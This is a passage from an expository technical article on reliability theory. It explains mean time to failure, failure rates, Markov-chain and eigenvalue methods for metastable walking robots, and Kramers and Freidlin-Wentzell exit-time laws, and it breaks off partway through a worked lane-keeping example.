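# Mean time to failure and failure rates as substitutes for probability-one safety

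## Why engineers measure how often a system fails, and the measures they use

When engineers cannot promise that a machine will never fail, they usually state how dependable it is by its mean time to failure (MTTF) or its failure rate. MTTF is the average time that a system runs before its first failure. The failure rate is the chance, per unit of time, that a working system will fail in the next short interval. Both measures belong to reliability theory. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the theory to nineteenth-century shipping and life insurers, who used it to help set profitable premiums.

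Control engineers would ideally prove that a system that starts in an acceptable state will always stay in acceptable states or, if chance is involved, will do so with probability one. This would be a stronger guarantee than an average or a rate, but for a large class of systems it is false and so cannot be proved.

### A walking robot on uneven ground

The compass gait walker is one of the simplest models of a walking robot. It has two rigid legs joined at a hip and no motor, and it walks down a gentle slope under gravity. On a perfectly even slope, given a suitable start, it walks forever. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) made the ground uneven by drawing the slope under each step at random around an average of 4 degrees, then computed how many steps the model takes on average before it falls. They compared two walkers that differ only in how the mass is distributed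 along the legs and at the hip. With a standard deviation of half a degree in the slope, one walker lasted about 180,000 steps on average and the other about 20.

A yes-or-no question about stability does not distinguish the two walkers. Both walk forever on even ground, and both are certain to fall eventually on ground whose slopes follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Byl and Tedrake borrow the physicists' word "metastable" for such machines, because "stable" is wrong and "unstable" poorly describes something that manages 180,000 steps. Their slides for a related talk, *Stability of passive dynamic walking on uneven terrain*, replace the question "Is your walker stable?" with "How stable is your walker?"

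The walker is certain to fall eventually because a Gaussian distribution gives some probability to slopes of any size, so every step carries some chance of a slope that no gait survives. If this chance is at least $p$ from every state the walker can be in, the chance of lasting $n$ steps is at most $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows for any $p$ above zero. If $p$ is one in a million, the walker has less than one chance in 20,000 of completing ten million steps.

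Even the best possible controller cannot always prevent failure. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give an example in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. At each step, the controller sets the state to any number it chooses, a Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation 1 shifts that number, and the system fails if the result lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The best policy is to choose zero every time, and it still fails on roughly 32% of steps. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) remarks more generally that unbounded disturbances eventually push a system out of a bounded set with probability one.

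There are exceptions. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that a system moving in discrete steps under independent, bounded disturbances has a positive chance of staying safe for ever, from at least one starting state, if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set. This is a smaller region that no sequence of permitted disturbances can push the system out of. Bounding the noise is therefore not enough by itself. Byl and Tedrake cut off all slopes outside the range from 0 to 8 degrees, and their walkers still had a finite expected life. Systems in continuous time can also be exceptions, for instance when the noise dies away as the system settles. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) gives conditions under which the chance of any failure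 after some late enough time is as small as one likes.

Outside these cases, good and bad walkers both fail eventually, but the good ones last longer.

### Time to failure, survival probability and failure rate

The safe set is the set of states in which the system counts as safe. For the walker it contains every state in which the robot is still up. Control engineers often describe it with a function of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Leaving the safe set is a failure, and the time to failure $T$ (also exit time, or first-passage time) is the moment at which this first happens:

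$$T = \inf\{t > 0 : x(t) \notin \mathcal{C}\},$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is the safe set. Only the first exit matters. A drone that clips a wall and bounces back into free air has failed, whatever it does afterwards. The definition in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) also stops the clock at the end of the mission, which is convenient when nothing after that point matters.

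Because the disturbances are random, $T$ is random, and the other measures describe its distribution. The survival probability $S(t) = P(T > t)$ is the chance that no failure has happened by time $t$, so $1 - S(t)$ is the chance that one has. For systems that move in steps, Cosner and colleagues call this second quantity the K-step exit probability, the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps.

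The failure rate $\lambda(t)$ looks only at the systems that have lasted until $t$:

$$\lambda(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(T \le t + \Delta \mid T > t)}{\Delta} = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}.$$

NIST compares the instantaneous failure rate to a speedometer reading. The rate applies to the present instant and may be different in the next, and units that have already failed no longer affect it. Electropedia, the online dictionary of electrical terms, lists "hazard rate" and "force of mortality" as other names for it. The second name comes from insurance.

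The simplest case is a failure rate that stays at one value $\lambda$. To survive until $t + \Delta$, a system has to survive until $t$ and then get through the short interval $\Delta$, which it does with probability close to $1 - \lambda\Delta$. So

$$S(t + \Delta) \approx S(t)\,(1 - \lambda\Delta).$$

Subtract $S(t)$, divide by $\Delta$ and let $\Delta$ shrink to zero, and the result is $S'(t) = -\lambda S(t)$. The solution that starts from certain survival, $S(0) = 1$, is

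$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This is the exponential law. When the rate changes with age, the same argument gives $S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(s)\,ds\right)$.

The MTTF is the average of $T$ over all the ways the randomness can turn out. One can get it from the survival curve without knowing anything else. A system's lifetime is the total of all the instants at which it still works, so the average lifetime is the total, over all instants, of the chance that it still works:

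$$\text{MTTF} = \int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt.$$

For the exponential distribution, the integral equals $1/\lambda$, so a system with a constant failure rate of 0.001 per hour has an MTTF of 1,000 hours.

Byl and Tedrake computed their averages by another route, which needs no survival curve. They divided the walker's possible states into a fine grid and worked out the probability $P_{ij}$ that one step takes it from state $i$ to state $j$. The expected number of steps $m_i$ from state $i$ is then one, for the step it is about to take, plus the average of the expected numbers from wherever that step lands:

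$$m_i = 1 + \sum_{j \text{ not fallen}} P_{ij}\, m_j.$$

This is an ordinary set of linear equations, with one unknown per state, and a computer solves it in one go.

Most systems with a constant failure rate fail before their mean time to failure (MTTF), though the name may suggest otherwise. Setting $t = 1/\lambda$ in the exponential law gives a survival probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. In the example in NIST's *Exponential*, the failure rate is 0.01 per hour, so the MTTF is 100 hours, and 63.21% of units have failed by then. Half have failed by hour 69. The mean is much higher than the median because a few units run for a very long time, with about 5% still running after 300 hours.

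The exponential law is also memoryless. In NIST's example, a unit that has already run for 500 hours has an expected 100 hours left, the same as a new one. This is often realistic for a system that fails through noise, because the effect of its starting state tends to fade. It seems wrong for a machine with bearings, which wear out.

### Three pumps with the same mean

Suppose that three makers each sell a pump with an MTTF of 1,000 hours.

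The steady pump has a constant failure rate of 0.001 per hour. The defect-prone pump has a 5% chance of failing within its first hour, because of some flaw in assembly, and if it gets through that hour it runs for about 1,053 hours and stops (0.95 × 1,053 is very nearly 1,000). The wearing pump hardly ever fails early. Its lifetimes cluster around 1,000 hours in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of, say, 50 hours. The chance that a new pump fails during a mission depends enormously on which one it is:

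| Length of mission | Steady pump | Defect-prone pump | Wearing pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 500 hours | 39% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 900 hours | 59% | 5% | 2% |
| 1,100 hours | 67% | 100% | 98% |

The pumps in the table all have the same MTTF, but the best choice depends on the length of the mission. For a 10-hour mission, the defect-prone pump is the worst choice by a factor of five. For 500 hours, it is far better than the steady pump. For 1,100 hours, the steady pump is the only one with a serious chance of lasting that long, even though it did very badly at 900 hours.

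A real product can go through all of these patterns in turn. NIST describes the usual failure rate over a product's life as a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate starts high and falls over a few weeks or months as the defective units fail, stays roughly level for most of the useful life, and rises again when materials wear out.

Adams makes the same point in *Reliability*, a short NASA tutorial, with two products whose mean life is 100 hours. One follows the exponential law and survives a 10-hour mission with probability 0.905. The other, whose lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours, survives with probability 0.988, so it is about one-eighth as likely to fail. By Adams's formulas, the two products are equally likely to survive for a little over 120 hours, and beyond that the exponential one is more likely to be still running. Adams also says that a reliability figure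 is incomplete without the period it covers, the function the item must perform and the operating conditions.

An MTTF alone gives little information about early failure. If half the units fail in the first minute and the other half last 2,000 hours, the MTTF is still 1,000 hours. The MTTF does limit how many units can last a long time, because the probability of lasting beyond time $t$ is at most the MTTF divided by $t$. With an MTTF of 1,000 hours, at most one unit in ten can outlast 10,000 hours.

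The right measure therefore depends on the question. Someone sending a new pump on a mission needs the probability that it will survive for the mission's length. Someone who wants to know whether a pump that has already run for 200 hours will fail in the next hour needs the failure rate at that age, which is 0.001 per hour for the steady pump and practically zero for the other two. Someone ordering replacements needs the MTTF, because in the long run each design uses up about one pump per 1,000 hours of service. The distinction stops mattering only when the failure rate is constant, because then any one of the three numbers determines the others.

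### Many copies, and the units of a rate

A failure rate that looks negligible for one machine may not be negligible for a fleet. If the rate is constant, the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the exposure, which is the total operating time of all copies of the system. The National Academies note in a report on defense systems that the actual number varies around this value according to the Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of independent random events.

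A machine with a failure rate $\lambda$ of one per million hours, running day and night, would last 114 years on average. Ten thousand such machines, each running for 3,000 hours a year, accumulate 30 million hours of exposure and should have about 30 failures annually. The chance of at least one failure in an exposure $E$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda E}$, which here is so close to one that a year without failures would suggest the estimated rate was wrong.

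Pooling hours like this is valid only if the failure rate is constant. Ten thousand hours on the wearing pump could mean a thousand new pumps on 10-hour missions, with practically no failures, or ten pumps running for about 1,000 hours each, of which roughly half fail. The formula for "at least one failure" also requires failures to be independent, since a single cause that hits every copy on the same day makes years with no failures and years with many failures both more likely.

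Engineers choose a unit of exposure that suits the item. Adams, in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, separates items that accumulate exposure continuously, in hours, cycles or miles, from items that operate only on demand, such as the solenoid in a car's starter. A tire's failure rate is the number of failures divided by total running time, while dividing a solenoid's failures by the number of attempts gives a probability of failure per demand. Failures are better counted per flight for an aircraft part that is under strain mainly at takeoff, and floods are better counted per year. Chips have so few failures per hour that their makers use the FIT, which Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* defines as the number of failures per billion operating hours.

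To convert a failure rate from one unit of exposure to another, such as from steps to hours, one has to know how many steps the system takes per hour. Byl and Tedrake's better walker falls once in about 180,000 steps, a rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ per step. Assuming for illustration that it takes one step a second, or 3,600 an hour, its failure rate is 0.02 per hour and its MTTF is 50 hours. In the chip makers' unit, that rate is 20 million FIT. The chance of a fall during a two-hour outing is $1 - e^{-0.04}$, or 3.9%. In a year with 500 hours of walking, the expected number of falls is ten, assuming someone stands the robot back up each time. Strictly, the measure for a machine that returns to service is the mean time between failures. At the same pace, the other walker, which falls once every 20 steps, would fall 180 times an hour.

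Multiplying a failure rate by a time gives the expected number of failures, which is close to the probability of at least one failure only when it is small. Adams's example is the hundred-year flood. At a constant rate of one flood per hundred years, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 9.5%, close to the 10% that multiplication gives. Over a hundred years, multiplication gives 100%, but the true chance is 63%.

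## How a noisy system comes to have a constant failure rate

Much of the arithmetic with failure rates works only if the rate is constant, which there is often good reason to expect when a system fails through noise. A walking robot on rough ground wobbles and recovers many times before it falls. *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability* (2014) describes this kind of failure as many independent returns to good states, followed by one quick excursion that ends in failure. Each return leaves the system in much the same condition, so its chance of failing soon does not depend on how long it has been running. This requires the system to recover quickly and fail rarely.

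### A walker that falls when it stumbles twice

A Markov chain is a model that moves at random among a list of states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. To study failure, engineers add one "failed" state, called an absorbing state, that the chain can enter but never leave, since only the first failure counts.

Saglam and Byl (2018), in *First Passage Value*, consider an unfair coin that lands heads 1% of the time, and count the tosses until two heads come in a row. If heads means a stumble, the coin is a crude model of a walking robot that stumbles on 1% of its steps and falls if it stumbles twice in a row. The robot has two working states, "steady" and "stumbling", where "stumbling" means that its last step was a stumble.

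Let $m_1$ be the expected number of steps to a fall from the steady state, and $m_2$ the number from the stumbling state. A steady walker takes one step, then is steady again with probability 0.99 or stumbling with probability 0.01. A stumbling walker takes one step, then is steady with probability 0.99 or on the ground. So

$$m_1 = 1 + 0.99\,m_1 + 0.01\,m_2, \qquad m_2 = 1 + 0.99\,m_1.$$

The first equation simplifies to $m_1 = 100 + m_2$. Substituting this into the second gives $m_2 = 100 + 0.99\,m_2$, so $m_2 = 10{,}000$ and $m_1 = 10{,}100$. Starting with a stumble shortens the walker's expected life by only about 1%.

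The chance of falling on each step, given no fall so far, settles down almost at once:

| Step | Starting steady | Starting with a stumble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.009901% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.009902% | 0.009901% |
| 5 | 0.009902% | 0.009902% |

By the fifth step the two columns agree to four significant figures, so the starting state has almost no effect. From then on the walker has a constant failure rate of about one fall per 10,099 steps.

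### The eigenvalue formula

The same calculation works for any number of working states. Put the probabilities of moving from each working state to each other working state into a matrix $\mathbf{T}$ (in bold, to keep it apart from the time to failure $T$), and the expected times to failure into a column $m$. The equations for the expected times become $m = \mathbf{1} + \mathbf{T}m$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Moving $\mathbf{T}m$ to the left gives

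$$m = (I - \mathbf{T})^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

The inverse exists as long as the system can reach failure from every working state. It equals the sum $I + \mathbf{T} + \mathbf{T}^2 + \dots$, and the entries of $\mathbf{T}^n\mathbf{1}$ are the probabilities of surviving $n$ steps from each state. The formula therefore adds up survival probabilities over time, as the integral for the MTTF does.

To find the steady failure rate, imagine a large number of copies of the system, and look only at those that have not failed. Suppose that a fraction $\varphi_i$ of them is in state $i$, and that after one more step the survivors are spread over the states in the same proportions. Then $\varphi$ is a quasi-stationary distribution. According to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025), the term comes from Bartlett, who pointed out that a process may take so long to be absorbed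 that its behavior in the meantime is worth studying. In symbols,

$$\varphi\,\mathbf{T} = \lambda_2\,\varphi.$$

The left side lists the fractions of the original copies that are still working and in each state after one step. Those fractions add up to the chance of surviving the step. The right side adds up to $\lambda_2$, because the $\varphi_i$ add up to one. So $\lambda_2$ is the chance of surviving one step, $\lambda_2^n$ is the chance of surviving $n$ steps, and the failure rate is $1 - \lambda_2$ per step. The average lifetime is

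$$\text{MTTF} = 1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda_2}.$$

A number that satisfies such an equation is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The full transition matrix, which includes the failed state, has all the eigenvalues of $\mathbf{T}$ plus an eigenvalue of exactly 1 that belongs to the failed state, so $\lambda_2$ is its second-largest eigenvalue. For the stumbling walker, $\lambda_2$ is the larger root of $\lambda^2 - 0.99\lambda - 0.0099 = 0$, which is about 0.99990098 and gives an MTTF of about 10,099 steps. In its quasi-stationary distribution, the walker is steady 99.01% of the time and stumbling 0.99% of the time. A stumbling walker falls with probability 0.01, so the overall chance of a fall at each step is 0.0099 × 0.01, or about one in 10,099.

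The formula is exact for a system that starts in its quasi-stationary distribution. For other starts it is an approximation, whose quality depends on the third-largest eigenvalue $\lambda_3$. If the eigenvalues are all different, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is a sum of terms that shrink as $\lambda_2^n$, $\lambda_3^n$ and so on. When $\lambda_3$ is well below $\lambda_2$ in size, only the first term matters after a few steps:

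$$S(n) \approx c\,\lambda_2^n.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the starting state and is close to one if early failure is unlikely. In the stumbling walker, $\lambda_3$ is about −0.0099, so each step removes about 99% of the remaining effect of the starting state. *Strong times and first hitting* (2016) describes explicit limits on how much the distribution of the time to failure can differ from an exponential distribution. These limits depend on the ratio between the time it takes for the effect of the starting state to fade and the mean time to failure.

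Darroch and Seneta proved that a finite chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution if every working state can reach every other, as Méléard and Villemonais (2011) report in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*. The survey also connects the theory to human ageing. Recent observations suggest that mortality rises more slowly at advanced ages and may even level off, although demographers long thought that it rose exponentially with age. In a process with a quasi-stationary distribution, the failure rate levels off because the survivors' distribution over the states stops changing.

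### The rimless wheel and the compass gait walker

Byl and Tedrake applied this method to two machines that walk downhill without a motor. The simpler one, the rimless wheel, is a hub with eight spokes that rolls by pivoting over one spoke after another. It loses energy whenever a spoke lands and gains energy as it rolls downhill. On an even slope of 8 degrees, its speed settles at 1.21 radians per second, measured when the supporting spoke is vertical.

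Byl and Tedrake then drew a new slope for each landing from a nearly Gaussian distribution with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The wheel's speed at the top of a step is enough to predict the next step, so they divided the speeds up to 2.5 radians per second into 250 values and calculated the outcome of the next step from each value on each of 601 possible slopes. The wheel failed if it was too slow to pass over the next spoke.

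The second-largest eigenvalue was 0.999998446, which gives an MTTF of about 643,600 steps. The third was about 0.5, so each step halves the remaining effect of the starting speed, and after 20 steps about a millionth is left. The expected time to failure therefore differed by less than half a percent between starting speeds.

The lifetimes of individual wheels still vary widely. Saglam and Byl show that when $\lambda_2$ is close to one, the standard deviation of the lifetime is nearly as large as the mean. By their formulas, one wheel in a hundred would fail within about 6,500 steps, and one in a hundred would last more than about 3 million steps.

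Byl and Tedrake also found that most of the wheel's failures were sudden drops from ordinary speeds, and relatively few came after the wheel had become very slow. Low speed would therefore be a poor warning sign for this machine.

The other machine was the compass gait walker, which had two versions. At 0.5 degrees of slope noise, the first lasted about 180,000 steps and the second about 20. In the first, each leg is more than three times as heavy as the hip, and its mass is off the middle of the leg. In the second, the legs and the hip weigh the same, and each leg's mass is at its midpoint. The second version has a narrower basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which it would settle into a steady gait on even ground. A walker outside its basin falls within one to four steps.

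Byl and Tedrake give two different mean times to failure for the better walker at 1.0 degree of noise, 390 steps and about 20. Their earlier conference paper, *Metastable Walking on Stochastically Rough Terrain*, contains the same discrepancy. Either way, doubling the noise to 1.0 degree shortens the walker's life by a factor of more than 400. As the noise grows, the distribution of the walker's states spreads out and comes closer to the edge of the basin. The next section gives formulas for how failure time depends on noise and safety margin.

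### The numerical ceiling near 10¹⁴ steps

At low noise, Byl and Tedrake could no longer compute the MTTF. Their eigenvalue calculation used ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and was accurate to about $10^{-14}$. An MTTF of $10^{14}$ steps means that $\lambda_2$ differs from 1 by only $10^{-14}$, so they could not distinguish such a machine from one that never falls. They marked this level on their plots as a numerical limit and treated the estimates above it as meaningless.

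The ceiling comes from the method of calculation. A computer can store a failure probability of $10^{-30}$, but it rounds the survival probability, $1 - 10^{-30}$, to 1, which loses the failure probability. Adding up small probabilities directly avoids this, as in the hand calculation of 0.0099 × 0.01. *Accurate calculations of stationary distributions and mean first passage times* (2015) extends the GTH algorithm, which is known for its accuracy, to mean times to failure. The algorithm removes states from the chain one at a time.

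An estimate of $10^{14}$ steps would not be believable even with better arithmetic. At one step a second, that many steps take about three million years. Whether a walker lasts that long depends on the chance of extremely rare slopes, which nobody has measured, and on small errors in the model. Byl and Tedrake note that their way of dividing up the states adds a little noise that the real machine does not have.

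### When the failure rate is not constant

Some systems forget their starting state too slowly for a single MTTF to describe them. Saglam and Byl propose a test for this, which they call the memory constant:

$$\frac{1-\lambda_2}{1-|\lambda_3|}.$$

The constant compares the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the system with the system's mean time to failure. It is about 0.000003 for the rimless wheel. In another example, a tourist moves at random among eight European cities until reaching Istanbul, and the constant is 0.37. The formula gives an average of 7.5 days to reach Istanbul, but the true average is 1.3 days from Athens and 10.7 days from Madrid.

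*Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation* (Er and Ankaralı, 2022) reports a milder case in a simulated hopping robot. Its $\lambda_2$ was 0.9917, which gives an MTTF of about 120 hops, and its $\lambda_3$ was 0.8602, so each hop removed only 14% of the effect of the starting state. The expected life depended strongly on the robot's starting height. In the worst cases, as Méléard and Villemonais point out, a system typically fails before its distribution settles, and the steady rate then applies only to the few copies of the system that survive unusually long.

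A system can also have more than one long-lasting regime. Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues (2000) show in *Metastability and Low Lying Spectra in Reversible Markov Chains* that, under certain conditions, each such regime has its own eigenvalue close to 1. The eigenvalue's distance from 1 is roughly the inverse of the average time before the system leaves that regime. If a robot can either walk normally or limp for a long time, its failure rate depends on which it is doing. Byl and Tedrake found a related problem with a motorized walker on ground that repeated every 7 meters. Several eigenvalues had magnitudes just below 1, and the distribution of states cycled instead of settling.

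A process with infinitely many states may have no quasi-stationary distribution. Méléard and Villemonais give the example of a population in which each individual leaves one descendant on average. It is certain to die out, but its expected time to extinction is infinite, so it has neither a finite MTTF nor a steady failure rate. *Exponential convergence to quasi-stationary distribution and Q-process* (2014) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a process to converge to a single quasi-stationary distribution at a uniform exponential rate from any starting point.

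Wear breaks a different assumption, that the transition probabilities stay the same. If the crude walker stumbles with probability $p$, its MTTF from the steady state is $(1+p)/p^2$. If its joints wear until it stumbles on 2% of steps instead of 1%, its expected remaining life, without further wear, falls from 10,100 steps to 2,550. If wear is slow compared with the time it takes for the effect of the walker's starting state to fade, the reciprocal of this MTTF is still a good estimate of the failure rate at each age, but the rate rises with age.

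A change in the surroundings can have a much larger effect. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, simulated a two-legged robot with a learned controller and pushed its torso at random. Each transition in their Markov chain was a full gait cycle, one step with each leg. When the robot received one of two kinds of forward push in 40% of cycles, the MTTF was infinite, because no sequence of these pushes could make it fall. The same was true of backward pushes of the same strength. When they mixed forward and backward pushes, still in 40% of cycles, the MTTF was 32,260 cycles, so testing the two directions separately would have missed the falls.

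The timing of the pushes also mattered. With a push in 2% of cycles, the robot lasted about 958,000 cycles on average when Talele and Byl excluded pushes from the first tenth of a second of each cycle, and about 4,900 when they allowed them.

Finally, a low steady failure rate does not protect a system that starts in a dangerous state. Talele and Byl found states from which their robot had more than a 99% chance of falling in the next cycle. In Saglam and Byl's tourist example, if Paris had a billion inhabitants, a tourist starting there would usually get stuck and take 10,823 days on average to reach Istanbul. From Kiev the average is 2,121 days, but hardly any trip takes about that long. Roughly four times in five the tourist goes straight to Istanbul within days, and otherwise goes to Berlin and then usually gets stuck in Paris. The constant $c$ in the survival formula is therefore about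 0.2 for a start in Kiev, because the steady rate describes only the one trip in five that lasts beyond the first few days.

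## How the time to failure grows with safety margin and shrinks with noise

The compass gait walker's mean time to failure drops steeply as the ground gets rougher, which is typical of systems that fail through weak noise. For the simplest such systems, a formula gives the mean time to failure from the noise strength and the distance to the edge of the safe set.

### A ball in a well

Ecologists often picture a system as a ball rolling on a curved surface, as Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, explain. The ball's position is the state of the system, and the bottom of a valley is a resting state. If $V(x)$ is the height of the surface at $x$, the ball moves according to

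$$dX = -V'(X)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

The first term makes the ball roll downhill at a speed equal to the slope. The second adds random pushes, which over a short time $\Delta t$ move the ball by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}$, independently of all earlier pushes.

Suppose that the slope is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. In 0.01 units of time the ball rolls back by 0.01, while a typical push moves it by 0.02, so single pushes often move it farther than the slope does. But they go uphill and downhill equally often and mostly cancel. Over a whole unit of time the ball rolls back by 1, while the pushes typically add up to only 0.2 in either direction. To stay where it is for that long, the ball needs pushes that add up to five standard deviations uphill, and to climb out of the well it needs even more. The chance of a total of five standard deviations or more uphill is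 about one in 3.5 million.

Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, turns this into a formula in a few lines. If the ball is to move at velocity $\dot x$, the pushes have to supply the difference between that velocity and the natural one, which is $\dot x + V'(x)$. The Gaussian probability of getting this during $\Delta t$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\dot x + V'(x))^2\,\Delta t}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

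Because the pushes are independent, the probabilities for successive intervals multiply, so their exponents add up. The probability that the ball follows a given path is therefore roughly $e^{-I/\sigma^2}$, with

$$I = \frac12\int \big(\dot x + V'(x)\big)^2\,dt.$$

Physicists call $I$ the action of the path. It measures how much the noise must push to move the system along that path. A fast climb needs strong pushes, which add a lot to the action because the formula squares them. A slow climb needs weaker pushes, but they must act against the slope for longer.

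The cheapest compromise follows from a little algebra in Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*. Since $(\dot x + V')^2 = (\dot x - V')^2 + 4\dot x V'$, and the integral of $\dot x V'$ over time is just the height gained, which is $\Delta V$,

$$I = \frac12\int \big(\dot x - V'(x)\big)^2\,dt + 2\,\Delta V.$$

The integral cannot be negative, and it is zero if $\dot x = V'$ throughout. The ball then climbs at each point as fast as it would roll down without noise, so the most likely escape path is the downhill path in reverse. The action of this path is $2\Delta V$, whatever the shape of the slope.

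The chance of an exit during any fixed stretch of time is therefore roughly $e^{-2\Delta V/\sigma^2}$. Berglund treats successive stretches as repeated attempts to leave. The average number of attempts is one over the chance that each succeeds, so the mean exit time grows like

$$e^{2\Delta V/\sigma^2}.$$

If there are several ways out, $\Delta V$ is the height of the lowest one, because exits over higher points become exponentially rare by comparison as the noise shrinks. Berglund also reports Day's proof that the exit time follows an exponential distribution in the limit of weak noise, so the system's failure rate is constant in that limit.

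Chemists knew the exponential as Arrhenius' law for the speed of reactions. Kramers' law, from 1940, adds the factor in front of it. For a ball that starts near the bottom $x_0$ of a well and has to pass a hilltop at $z$,

$$\text{mean exit time} \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{V''(x_0)\,|V''(z)|}}\;e^{2\Delta V/\sigma^2}.$$

The second derivatives measure how sharply the surface curves at the bottom and top. In several dimensions, the width of the pass matters too, and a wider pass shortens the time to failure. According to Berglund, the multidimensional formula was not fully proved until 2004.

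Nolting and Abbott apply Kramers' law to a model lake that can settle at either a low or a high level of phosphorus. The barrier to leaving the low level is 0.036 high, and the barrier to leaving the high level is 0.047. At a noise strength of 0.2, the law gives a mean time of about 40 time units before the lake leaves the low level and 70 before it leaves the high level, though the formula is only rough for noise this strong. Halving the noise quadruples the exponents in the formula and raises the times to roughly 9,000 and 80,000.

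The lake also shows why quick recovery is a poor measure of safety. The lake leaves the low-phosphorus state sooner than the other state because its valley is shallower, even though it recovers faster from small disturbances, at a rate of 0.90 per time unit against 0.80. A standard stability analysis would use those rates to rank the low-phosphorus state as the more stable of the two. Engineers who tune a controller for fast recovery from small errors could also mistake quick recovery for safety.

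### Systems that have no landscape

Most systems with more than one variable have no surface to roll on. A walking robot, for instance, goes around a cycle, and no surface lets a ball roll downhill in a circle. Freidlin and Wentzell solved this problem around 1970 by keeping the action and dropping the landscape. Let the system follow

$$dX = b(X)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $b(X)$ is its velocity without noise, or drift. The action of a path $\varphi$ is half the integral of the squared difference between its actual velocity and the drift:

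$$I[\varphi] = \frac12\int \big\|\dot\varphi(t) - b(\varphi(t))\big\|^2\,dt.$$

The quasi-potential $Q(z)$ is the smallest action of any path from the resting state to $z$, however long the path takes. Where a landscape exists, $Q(z)$ is twice the height of $z$ above the resting state. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, a push in a noisy direction adds less to the action than an equal push in a quieter one.

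The main theorem concerns the lowest value of $Q$ on the edge of the safe set, written $Q^*$. As the noise shrinks,

$$\sigma^2 \ln\big(\text{mean exit time}\big) \to Q^*,$$

so the mean exit time grows roughly like $e^{Q^*/\sigma^2}$. The exit also becomes almost certain to happen close to the point on the edge where $Q$ is lowest. Aleksian and Villeneuve (2025), in *Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications*, list the usual conditions. The safe set has to be bounded and contain a single resting state, to which every state in the set returns if there is no noise. The drift has to point inward everywhere on the edge, and the noise has to act in every direction, at least at the edge and at the resting state.

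The condition on the drift restricts the theorem to safe sets that exclude states where failure is unavoidable even without noise. For example, a drone flying toward a wall too fast to stop is in such a state, although it is still in free air.

Without a landscape, the most likely route out of a resting state need not be the reverse of the route back. Yan illustrates this with a two-variable model by Maier and Stein, which has two resting states and a pass between them. A parameter $\beta$ changes how the flow circulates without moving the resting states or the pass. The straight route up to the pass has the same action for every $\beta$, and up to $\beta = 3$ no other route has less. Beyond that, a curved route that takes advantage of the circulation has less action, although the system still returns from the pass along the straight line. An engineer who considered only the straight route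 would then overestimate the time to failure.

A collision between two moving objects can also be treated as an exit, where the safe set is all pairs of positions that are far enough apart. In *Freidlin-Wentzell collision-laws between self-stabilizing diffusions*, Jabir and Tugaut (2026) study two objects that would each stay in their own valley without noise. They prove that the time to the first near-collision also grows exponentially as the noise shrinks, and that near-collisions concentrate in the places that both objects can reach with the least combined push from the noise.

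### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives the exponent but not the factor in front of the exponential, so it is not enough to calculate a failure rate per hour. For example, measuring the exit time in years instead of seconds divides it by about 31 million, which subtracts about 17 from its logarithm. The theorem multiplies the logarithm by $\sigma^2$ and lets $\sigma$ go to zero, so the 17 disappears and the limit is the same in both units. The exponent is more useful for comparing designs whose factors are likely to be similar.

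Kramers' law gives the factor in front of the exponential for a ball in a well, but Aleksian and Villeneuve say that proving it under Freidlin and Wentzell's general assumptions is an open problem. Yan thinks this factor is usually the main reason predictions disagree with experiments at moderate noise.

Moderate noise can also change the most likely way out. If the route with the least action is narrow and one with slightly more action is wide, the wide one can account for most of the exits because many more paths run through it. Yan cites simulations of a fluid between two sliding plates, in which the rare transitions did not follow the path of least action. An engineer who guards only the least-action exit could miss the one where most failures occur.

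### A worked example

For a linear system with one variable, the whole calculation is possible, including the factor. Let $X$ be a vehicle's distance from the center of its lane, and suppose that steering corrects deviations in proportion to their size:

$$dX = -\theta X\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

With $\theta$ equal to 1 per second, a deviation shrinks to 37% of its size in one second if there is no noise. The vehicle is safe while $|X|$ is below $a$. If there were no edge, its position would settle into a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation

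$$s = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\theta}}.$$

This is the typical size of its everyday wobble, and $a/s$ is the safety margin measured in wobbles.

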